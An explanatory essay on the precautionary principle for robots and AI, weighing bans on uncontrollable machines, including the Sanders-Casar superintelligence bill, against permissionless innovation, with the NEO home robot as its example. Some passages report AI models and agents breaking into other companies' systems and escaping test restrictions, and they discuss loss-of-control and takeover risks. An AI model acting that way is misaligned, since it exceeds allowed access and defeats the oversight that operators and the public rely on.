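# The precautionary principle applied to robots and AI: banning machines that cannot be controlled, or letting innovation proceed

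## What the precautionary principle says and what makes a machine uncontrollable

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against an activity that threatens serious or irreversible harm. Governments developed the principle to deal with pollution. According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the United Nations General Assembly gave it its first international recognition in 1982, and it later spread from the environment to food safety and public health. Applying it to robots and artificial intelligence (AI) is newer and more difficult, because the feared harm comes from what a machine does, and some machines now change what they do after they leave the factory.

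NEO is such a machine, a humanoid robot for the home from the Californian company 1X. It weighs 66 pounds, can lift more than 150 and costs early buyers $20,000. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised that NEO would arrive with a few basic skills, such as opening the door to guests and fetching things, and would learn more in use. For a chore NEO cannot yet do, the owner can book a 1X expert to guide it through the job, and the robot learns from the session. Software updates add further abilities. NEO also learns skills in simulation, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

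So the robot in the kitchen a year after delivery is no longer quite the robot that 1X tested. 1X might have to prove that NEO is safe before it may work there, or a regulator, or an injured owner in court, might have to prove that it is dangerous. Whoever carries the burden also has to know whether the proof is about the robot as delivered or the robot it becomes.

### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

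Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is mildly worded, ruling out one reason for delay and leaving nearly everything else open. Under it, a state that faces "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

A group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), asked for more in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their statement that once an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautions even without a full scientific account of cause and effect. Two years later, the European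 Commission wrote its Communication for officials who have to apply the principle, and partly to stop governments from passing off protectionism as precaution.

The three texts differ first on what triggers the principle. Rio's Principle 15 concerns harm to the environment. A robot that tips boiling water over a toddler does no such harm, so anyone who applies the principle to NEO is arguing by analogy. The Wingspread group included human health and set no threshold of seriousness. That wording easily covers NEO, but it also covers ordinary objects such as stepladders. Under the Commission's text, someone must first identify a possible harmful effect, and scientists must evaluate it as far as the data allow. Officials may then act if the risk is still uncertain and there are reasonable grounds for concern that it exceeds what society has chosen to accept.

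Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts that the precautionary principle helps with AI, partly because experts disagree so sharply about AI's dangers that the state of knowledge may not justify invoking it. This objection is weak against the European Commission's version of the principle. The Commission told officials to take account of a minority scientific view if its holders are credible, and quoted a World Trade Organization ruling that disagreement among qualified scientists may itself be a sign of scientific uncertainty. On that reading, the disagreement among AI researchers is more a reason to invoke the principle than to set it aside.

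Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread group put it on the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public". In the European Union, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must in most cases demonstrate that a product is dangerous, but the law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the company proves otherwise. Officials may shift the burden to the makers of other products case by case, but the Commission refused to make that a general rule.

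The texts also differ in what they let governments do. The Rio Declaration mentions only cost-effective measures. The Wingspread group named no particular measure but wanted an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action. The Commission's options range from doing nothing to a total ban, with research funding and public warnings in between.

### The Commission's six tests

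Any measure in that range has to pass six tests. One is proportionality, which requires officials to match the measure to their chosen level of protection, not to aim for zero risk, and to look for milder ways to achieve the same protection. For NEO, they might limit its strength or keep it away from small children before considering a ban on its sale. The Commission also wrote that in some cases a ban is the only possible response.

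Non-discrimination requires treating like cases alike, so a Chinese humanoid robot and a Californian one with the same faults must face the same rule. Consistency means that when data on a new risk are scarce, the measure should resemble those already in force in equivalent areas with good data. For a home robot, a fair comparison would be a treadmill or a powered garage door, neither of which is banned.

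Then officials must weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of not acting, over the short and the long term. The Commission wanted more than an economic calculation, and it held that public health outweighs economic considerations. That ranking helps less when restricting a machine could also harm health, as it could if NEO lets a frail person go on living at home.

The fifth test is review. Officials must re-examine a measure as evidence comes in, but it stays in force while the science is incomplete and the risk still looks too high to impose on society. The Commission tied the timing of reviews to the growth of knowledge rather than to a fixed date. Such reviews are uncommon, according to the OECD study *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. Bans tend to strengthen the belief that a technology is intolerably dangerous, which makes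 them harder to lift. The OECD also noted that there is little guidance on who must produce the evidence for a review.

Under the last test, a measure may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. For machinery, European lawmakers have assigned much of that responsibility to the maker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it. If the machine has "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must include hazards that the maker can foresee at that point as part of the machine's intended evolution. Compliance becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). For six higher-risk categories, an outside body must check the maker's work. These categories include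 safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

This partly answers the question about NEO. The maker must supply the proof before sale, and that proof covers only the learning that the maker intends and can foresee. The regulation may not apply to NEO at all, because it exempts household appliances that fall under the Union's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A warehouse that bought the same robot could not rely on that exemption.

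### Weak and strong forms

Most disputes about the principle arise because people have different versions in mind. The weak form permits precautionary measures under uncertainty and requires officials to consider their costs. Principle 15 is an example because it calls for "cost-effective" measures. The strong form forbids an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) is an example. The club's board copied most of Principle 15, dropped "cost-effective", and added an opening sentence that requires the proponent to prove "the harmlessness of the activity". Read literally, that requirement would keep NEO out of every home until 1X proved that the robot does no harm.

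European medicines law comes close to the strong form of the principle. The European Commission explained that authorities may not approve a substance until they can evaluate its risk to health with sufficient certainty, although they may exceptionally approve it for tests. New medicines still reach patients because companies can use these tests to gather the evidence.

Robots that learn fit this scheme badly. A tablet sold in a pharmacy has the same composition as the one tested in the trial, but a learning robot such as NEO can change after it is approved. A proof that NEO is harmless would have to cover everything it might come to do, which is probably impossible. Otherwise the authorities would have to approve it again with every update, which would be slow. Anyone who wants to apply the strong form of the principle to learning machines has to choose one of these options or accept something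 less than proof.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A regulator who decides before the evidence is complete can restrict a technology that would have proved safe, which is a false alarm, or permit one that proves harmful, which is a missed danger. A city deciding whether to let delivery robots use its pavements, for example, could make either mistake.

| | The robot would prove safe | The robot would prove harmful |
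|---|---|---|
| The city allows it | No error: residents get cheap deliveries and see fewer vans | Missed danger: the robot knocks people over before anyone acts |
| The city restricts it | False alarm: vans keep the work, along with their own accidents | No error: the injuries never happen |

Officials learn about missed dangers much faster than about false alarms. A missed danger injures people and makes the news, whereas a pavement without robots could be the result of either a false alarm or a restriction that prevented harm. The OECD likewise says it is very hard to know whether a precautionary measure has been effective, because analysts often cannot reconstruct what would have happened without it.

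No set of rules can eliminate both false alarms and missed dangers. The European Commission acknowledged this trade-off in an annex on method. Assessors who lack data may assume the worst, and if they do so repeatedly, they will exaggerate the real risk but gain some assurance that they have not underestimated it. They accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that the principle is incoherent starts with the case in the lower left cell of the table, where the precaution itself causes harm.

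### Three senses of "uncontrollable"

Calls to ban machines that people cannot control are also ambiguous, because "uncontrollable" can mean that operators cannot reliably predict what a machine does, cannot reliably correct it, or cannot reliably stop it. Ordinary machines can have one of these failings without the others.

Many robotic lawnmowers move at random inside a boundary wire. Nobody can predict where the mower will be in ten minutes, but people accept this because the wire holds it in and the owner can switch it off. The Machinery Regulation applies similar logic to self-evolving machines. It requires a control system that keeps the machine within its "defined task and movement space", but does not require the maker to foresee every movement.

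Homes have no boundary wire to keep a robot away from the stove or the baby. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they completed 56% of the trials. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only a finished job counted. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour managed 9%, so progress is quick. The 56% result suggests that a maker can promise little about what its robot will do in the next house, though it doesn't measure danger, since a half-folded towel hurts no one. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) pointed out that rare events matter more for safety and that demonstrations reveal almost nothing about them.

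A ban on machines that nobody can predict would therefore cover a great many machines. Its scope depends partly on whether it covers only robots that keep learning after sale. The Machinery Regulation leaves "self-evolving" out of its definitions, and Intertek (2025), a testing company, set out a reading of the term that includes most machine-learning components, even those that stopped learning before they left the factory. Testing companies stand to gain business from a wide reading, but the reasoning holds up, because a trained system can surprise its operators in a new situation whether or not it is still learning.

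A machine can be predictable and easy to stop, yet impossible for its owner to correct. If a smart thermostat has a fault that turns on the heating at three every morning and its maker has gone bankrupt, the owner can predict the fault and stop it by pulling the thermostat off the wall, but cannot fix it. The Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine "at all times" to keep it safe. A ban on machines that fail this test would in effect require makers to keep maintaining their machines. NEO would pass as long as 1X stayed in business and kept sending updates, although each update can also bring new behaviour.

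An airliner at cruising height is predictable, and its pilots constantly correct its course, but no switch can safely halt it in mid-air. A machine's safe state is the condition in which it does least harm once it stops its task, and an airliner's is on the ground. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to aircraft, but it allows for the same problem in other machines. It requires an emergency stop except on hand-held or hand-guided machines and on machines where the device would not reduce the risk. A literal ban on machines that people cannot stop would ground every airliner, so a workable ban has to depend on whether a machine can reach its safe state in time. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot carrying a pot of soup downstairs, for example, may make it fall instead of bringing it to a safe state.

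Whether a ban on uncontrollable machines would cover NEO thus depends on what "uncontrollable" means. The ban would probably cover NEO if the word means unpredictable, but not if it means impossible to correct. If it means impossible to stop, NEO would probably be allowed as long as 1X can show that it stops without falling on someone. If legislators don't define the word in the statute, the courts will have to choose its meaning.

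Some people would ban any machine that its operators cannot control, and lift the ban only after the maker proves that they can. Others defend permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms when they appear. A third group would allow robots and AI systems only if people can stop them, a policy the European Parliament favoured in its 2017 resolution on robotics.

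## The case for banning machines that cannot be controlled

Advocates of a ban on uncontrollable machines reason from four premises:

1. If people lose control of a sufficiently capable machine, the harm could be enormous and impossible to undo.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.
3. No developer has shown that it can control such a machine.
4. When a possible harm is that large, that permanent and that hard to estimate, the developer must show control before building.

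Together, the four premises imply that nobody may build such a machine yet. The last premise applies the strong form of the precautionary principle to one kind of machine, and most of the disagreement is about it. Someone can accept the other three and still prefer to let companies build in small steps and stop them when something goes wrong.

Most advocates have in mind superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks, rather than household robots such as NEO. But their evidence that developers lack control comes from systems that companies already run. In September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders pointed out, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems, the best known being a July break-in by OpenAI agents.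 In Meta's case, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the model had internet access because someone had misconfigured a test. That makes the model look less skilled at evading restrictions, but a company that cannot keep its own test sealed has not shown that it can control its AI.

The companies once accepted something close to the fourth premise. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards could not keep up, and OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Each company also judges for itself, under those promises, whether it has lost control. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who sponsors a ban with Sanders, objected to voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance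 for risk. That "is not how this works in any other industry", he said in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a reason to place the burden of proof on developers even when nobody can say how likely a disaster is. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he worked out when it is reasonable to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin.

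Suppose a government scores a superintelligence that people control at +100, one that escapes control at −1,000, and never building one at 0. The worst outcome is −1,000 if the government allows the machine and 0 if it bans it, so maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, favours a ban whatever the odds. A government that uses expected value instead needs the probability *p* of losing control. Allowing the machine has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is above zero only if *p* is below about 9%. If nobody can tell whether *p* is 2% or 20%, the government can't use expected value to decide.

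Maximin is absurd as a rule for all of life. The economist John Harsanyi observed in 1975 that it would stop people from flying to a much better job in another city, since the plane might crash. Gardiner therefore confined it to decisions that meet certain conditions, mostly taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept. Gardiner also required that the threats be realistic, so that people can't win an argument by inventing a catastrophe.

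Superintelligence meets the condition about probabilities fairly well. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Their answers give no probability for such a catastrophe, and there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate one. The survey also suggests that the threat is realistic, since so many specialists would be unlikely to take an invented one seriously, although most of those polled did not share the view. Human extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes.

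The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and the parents of a child with an incurable disease would not consider a cure a minor gain. Defenders of a ban can reply that less capable AI would remain legal and might find many of the same cures, so people would lose only the additional benefits of superintelligence, though nobody knows how large those would be. Gardiner's argument also works only if the worst outcome under a ban is tolerable, which it would not be if a rival country built the machine anyway.

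NEO meets almost none of these conditions. Regulators and insurers can count burns and falls as robots enter homes, so they will be able to estimate the probabilities over time. A death caused by the robot would be terrible, but societies already accept the risk of deaths at home from stairs and gas cookers. And people who cannot lift a laundry basket care a good deal about the help a robot could give them.

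### Risks of ruin

Gardiner's argument is weaker once somebody produces a reliable probability. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors made an argument that avoids this weakness. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which is about genetically modified crops, not AI, argues that even a small, known chance of ruin is unacceptable, where ruin means harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed.

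Part of their case is that a small risk of ruin, repeated often enough, makes ruin almost certain. If each exposure carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, a civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand exposures and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. They also argued that harm which lasts for ever is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, outweighs every finite benefit, so cost-benefit analysis stops working.

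The argument that any chance of infinite harm justifies a ban also counts against banning advanced AI, because a ban carries some tiny chance of ruin too. For instance, AI might have stopped a pandemic that people cannot stop alone. If both options risk infinite harm, we cannot rank them by expected harm. Taleb and his co-authors tried to avoid this problem by applying their rule only to harms that spread without limit. They left small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because the damage from an accident stays largely local.

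The argument from repeated exposure is stronger, but it assumes that the danger does not shrink. Suppose the chance of ruin starts at one in a thousand and halves with each new generation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The total chance of ruin, over any number of generations, is then at most one in 500. Whether the risk from AI falls like that depends on whether the ability to control models grows faster than the models' abilities. Supporters of a ban think the opposite is happening, and the incidents that Sanders's office listed are some evidence for their view.

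Software that can copy itself between networks could do the kind of spreading harm that Taleb's group had in mind, but a home robot that spills boiling water could not. Still, 1X sends software updates to its robots, and one faulty update could make thousands fail on the same night. This would not be ruin, because the survivors could unplug their robots and sue, but it is a good reason to send updates to a few homes first.

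### The 2025 statement and public opinion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

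The statement's scientific condition turns the third premise into a test that is hard to pass. The one-sentence statement contains no exception like the one that lets drug companies test unapproved medicines, and it is not obvious how scientists could agree that a machine is safe if nobody may build it. They might reach agreement through mathematical proof or experiments on weaker systems, though a weaker system may behave well only because it is weak. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own leaders speak of a risk of extinction.

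The condition about public buy-in is more unusual, since regulators do not ask voters whether they support a new blood-pressure drug. The signatories presumably reasoned that a machine able to displace everyone concerns everyone, but they did not say how much support would be enough or which public they meant.

In the United States, at least, that public buy-in was missing when the statement came out. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or none ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. A campaigning organisation paid for that poll, and "until someone proves it safe" is an easy phrase to agree with. Gallup offered Americans a less leading choice the same year, and 80% preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, though people who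 support rules may not support a prohibition.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported in September on a poll showing that Americans had grown more concerned about AI's environmental impacts over the past year. Someone who resents a data centre's demand for water and electricity may well want AI companies to slow down without having any view on superintelligence. Campaigners overstate support for their ban when they count that person as a supporter.

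### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He and Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. They released a short summary with the announcement on 3 September 2026 and introduced the full text on 23 September.

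*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives two definitions of superintelligence from the bill text. A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published three weeks earlier, counts overthrowing or undermining the US government as disempowerment.

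The pause would start at once and apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. That threshold is low by 2026 standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as many operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, Stan reported, only companies with a charter from the department could build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

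Under the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and never do business again. The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

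The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has little chance of becoming law soon. Fortune rated its chances as poor in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some likely supporters also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

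In November, Casar proposed a smaller version, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it in the new Congress.

### Systems already on sale

The wording of the ban changed between the two September dates. In their summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition fairly describes a good chatbot. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day the summary appeared, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI on a level with people. A prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence that the ban covered Astra.

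Under the bill as introduced, a system has to outperform people in most domains, not just match them in a broad range. This is an improvement, but courts would still have to decide how to count domains and which humans to compare the system with. A current model may well outperform the average adult in most written subjects but do worse than the best specialist in each.

A second clause undoes much of the improvement by also outlawing any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, examined this clause closely. The bill lists six such traits, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, whether inside a company or outside it. One is the capacity to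 "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, deceiving humans, helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying its own functions.

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. By their account, frontier models on sale in September 2026 had at least two of the traits. Reason also cited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling is a "great" acceleration, but "automate" would be harder to dispute because the sponsors used that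 word themselves. Because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, an engineer could be prosecuted without intending a breach.

The clause might even cover household robots such as NEO. On a literal reading, a robot that learns from its owner's corrections could be modifying its own functions. A sensible court would probably ask whether learning to fold towels "could lead to" superintelligence and decide that the clause doesn't apply, but a law with 20-year sentences should not depend on courts reading it sensibly.

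Casar answered such worries by saying that the bill would not pause all AI. That is true, because a spam filter has none of the six traits, but it does not help the models that businesses use every day. A better answer is the department's power, described in the summary, to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might keep its product legal by training a trait out of it. This is plausible for help with bioweapons, but much less so for speeding up AI research, which consists largely of writing and testing code. A model that could not do that would probably be a poor programmer in general.

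The sponsors could also accept that their law would cover today's frontier models. Casar wanted Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", and he and Sanders think companies have already built some. If they are right, the law would be working as intended. Legislators should then debate it as a ban on much of the present industry.

### A ban with no end date

The European Commission's review test makes precautionary measures provisional. The 2025 statement fits that test because it sets conditions for lifting its prohibition. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quoted the statement and both conditions in its findings. It would have halted the construction of new data centres only until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The September bill's ban on superintelligence,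 unlike its pause, has no end.

The four premises support a ban that lasts until a developer shows that people can control its system. A permanent ban needs a fifth premise, that no developer could ever show this. Sanders described his target as "systems that humanity cannot fully control", but the bill's first definition depends only on a system's capability. Under that definition, a superhuman system would still be illegal even if a company proved beyond reasonable doubt that people could correct and stop it.

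Some of the bill's supporters seem to want something less final than a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told reporters that a ban would be a good thing "for the foreseeable future". A later Congress can also repeal any statute, so "permanent" means only that nobody has to review the ban and that its opponents need a majority to end it. Supporters might reasonably worry that a ban with a built-in exit would encourage companies to keep everything ready for the day it ends. But if ending the ban required proof that the machines could be controlled, companies would also have a reason to fund the research that could provide it.

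The condition for ending the pause is also flawed, because it depends on staffing and rules rather than on evidence about AI. Congress could prolong the pause for years without voting to do so, by refusing to fund the department. A president who wanted to end it could hire quickly and issue minimal rules.

### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues argued that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claimed that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, binding on states whether or not they have signed a treaty about AI. In their view, the principle began in environmental law but now covers any threat to human existence, even one that science has yet to confirm. They also relied on the right to life in human rights law, which requires states both to refrain from killing people and to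 protect them from others, including private companies. By their argument, a government may not cite scientific uncertainty about extinction as its reason for not regulating AI developers.

The argument's starting point is the easiest part to challenge. Druzin and colleagues conceded that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal contours, and international judges have been cautious. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined in 1998 to decide whether the principle had become general international law. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend in that direction. The International Court of Justice went further in its 2025 opinion on climate change, treating precaution as part of the care that states owe in trying to prevent environmental harm. Extending the principle to software would be another large step.

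The right to life offers a stronger basis, although courts have mostly applied it to dangers that officials knew about. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier, and nobody disputes that methane can explode. By contrast, Druzin and colleagues acknowledged that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI could end humanity. The human rights argument therefore needs the precautionary principle to justify acting without that consensus, and is only as strong as the argument for applying the principle.

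Even a court that accepted the whole argument would find a duty to regulate rather than ban. A government could probably meet that duty with licences and inspections, along the lines of the new department in the Sanders bill, and leave superintelligence legal for companies that met the conditions. Enforcing that duty would be harder still. The United States has ratified the main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the treaty's committee. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

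## The case for allowing new technology by default

Supporters of permissionless innovation put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a machine. In their view, 1X may sell NEO without asking permission, and an official who wants to stop the sale must first show that the likely harm outweighs what people would lose if it were stopped.

The losses from needlessly banning a technology are hard to see. A widower who falls while carrying laundry downstairs won't complain to his senator that a ban kept him from buying a robot to carry it. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) that such "unseen costs" make precaution a bad starting point. A ban also leaves existing dangers in place, such as drunk drivers in a city that bans driverless cars.

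Thierer also thinks that people learn to make machines safe mostly by using them. 1X can test NEO in a hundred kitchens and still miss a hazard in the next one, such as a glass table. A ban on use stops that learning. Rules written in advance may also guard against the wrong thing, because the people who write them can only plan for harms they have imagined. This argument is persuasive for small, frequent accidents such as dropped pans, which 1X can learn from, but it doesn't apply to an accident that leaves no survivors to learn from it.

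Regulators are no better at imagining good uses. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) contrasts computing with the telephone. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to sell computers or software, whereas under the American telephone monopoly, which regulators protected, innovation often meant a longer cord or a new colour of handset. The contrast supports allowing new technology by default, but a home computer in 1980 could hardly injure anyone, and the telephone rules existed mainly to manage a monopoly.

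### Thierer against a robotics commission

Thierer first defended this position in his book *Permissionless Innovation*, then applied it to robots in reply to a proposal by the law professor Ryan Calo. Calo's 2014 Brookings paper, *The case for a federal robotics commission*, opened with Toyota drivers who said their cars had accelerated by themselves. Some experts suspected the software, and the road safety agency had to borrow engineers from NASA to investigate. Calo wanted a federal body with its own expertise in robots that would advise other agencies and, at least at first, make no rules.

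Thierer (2014), in *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, argued that innovators should be considered "innocent until proven guilty" unless a thorough benefit-cost analysis shows a clear need for immediate restraint. He doubted that a federal robotics commission would stay advisory and expected the big robot companies to capture it, as airlines had captured the Civil Aeronautics Board and broadcasters the Federal Communications Commission. He also saw no way to regulate robots without regulating the computers inside them.

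Calo had warned that other countries would overtake the United States. In his full essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer asked whether America had needed a Federal Steam Agency to lead in steam power. His model was the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for online commerce, which called for governments to let the private sector lead and to avoid undue restrictions.

The history of aviation supports Thierer's argument less than he suggests. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes, and passengers got cheaper flights. But Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. The risk of capture is a good reason to distrust an agency that decides who may compete. Few people want to abolish the FAA, even though safety agencies can be captured too.

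Thierer's position has barely changed since, though he now applies it to AI in general and not only to drones and driverless cars. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, by Thierer, Castillo and Russell, recommended "prudence, patience" and permissionless innovation for AI. In August 2023, when two senators proposed a digital regulator with licensing powers, Thierer replied that it "would do nothing but hobble America" (Technology Liberation Front, 2023).

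### Remedies after the harm

Thierer would rely mainly on laws that apply after something goes wrong. If NEO burns a child, the parents can sue 1X under product liability law. A safety agency can seek a recall, which for a robot may require only a software update, and consumer protection law can punish a company that lied about what its robot does. He would add voluntary standards and restrict technology in advance only where analysis shows a clear need.

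The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies, would similarly judge AI by its results. Its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposed that regulators ask whether consumers were injured, whether the operator had adequate controls, and whether it remedied the harm. Penalties would rise with the negligence and the damage. ITIF wanted to hold operators responsible rather than developers, arguing that operators choose how to use an algorithm. That works for a bank that buys a loan-scoring program, but it works badly for NEO, because the owner presses the button while the maker changes the robot's behaviour overnight.

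All these remedies work only if somebody can repair the harm or pay for it, the victim can trace it to a defendant, and the defendant or an insurer has enough money. Calo's Toyota example shows how hard tracing can be. NASA's engineers found no electronic fault that explained the accelerations. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury nevertheless held Toyota liable for a fatal 2007 crash, after experts who had spent months inside the company's source code testified that the software was defective. Thierer could fairly say that the court coped with a new technology. But the verdict came about six years after the crash, and few victims can afford such experts.

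Lawmakers can make it easier to trace harm to a defective product without requiring approval in advance. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also allows a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

A harder problem is that liability deters too little when an injurer cannot pay for the damage, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that removes the risk would cost far less than the expected harm to society, but more than the shareholders' expected loss, so they would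 have no financial reason to buy it.

Compulsory insurance would close that gap if insurers could cover the whole loss. Insurers would not do this for nuclear power, so in 1957 the US Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money to back it. Liability would also fail in the case of human extinction, because there would be nobody left to sue. It is a reasonable substitute for precaution with household robots, because their accidents are mostly local and their makers keep records. It is a poor substitute for the disasters that advocates of a ban on superintelligence want to prevent.

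### Three of ITIF's cases since 2019

ITIF's ten effects of precaution on AI are:

- slower and costlier development
- less innovation
- lower quality
- less adoption
- slower economic growth
- fewer options for consumers
- higher prices
- worse service
- fewer social benefits
- weaker competitiveness and national security

Many of them are the same loss in different parts of the economy, since a product that never appears reduces innovation, adoption and choice. ITIF's examples are more useful, because enough time has passed to see how several of them turned out.

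In its report, ITIF predicted that Illinois's law on biometric data, which requires written consent before a company scans a face or fingerprint, would leave residents with fewer services and punish companies for harmless scans. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a suit over photo tagging. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, and legislators limited the damages the next year, so ITIF was right that the penalties had become disproportionate. But the law also applied to Clearview AI, a company few people had heard of when the report came out, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking anyone. To settle a suit in 2022, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States.

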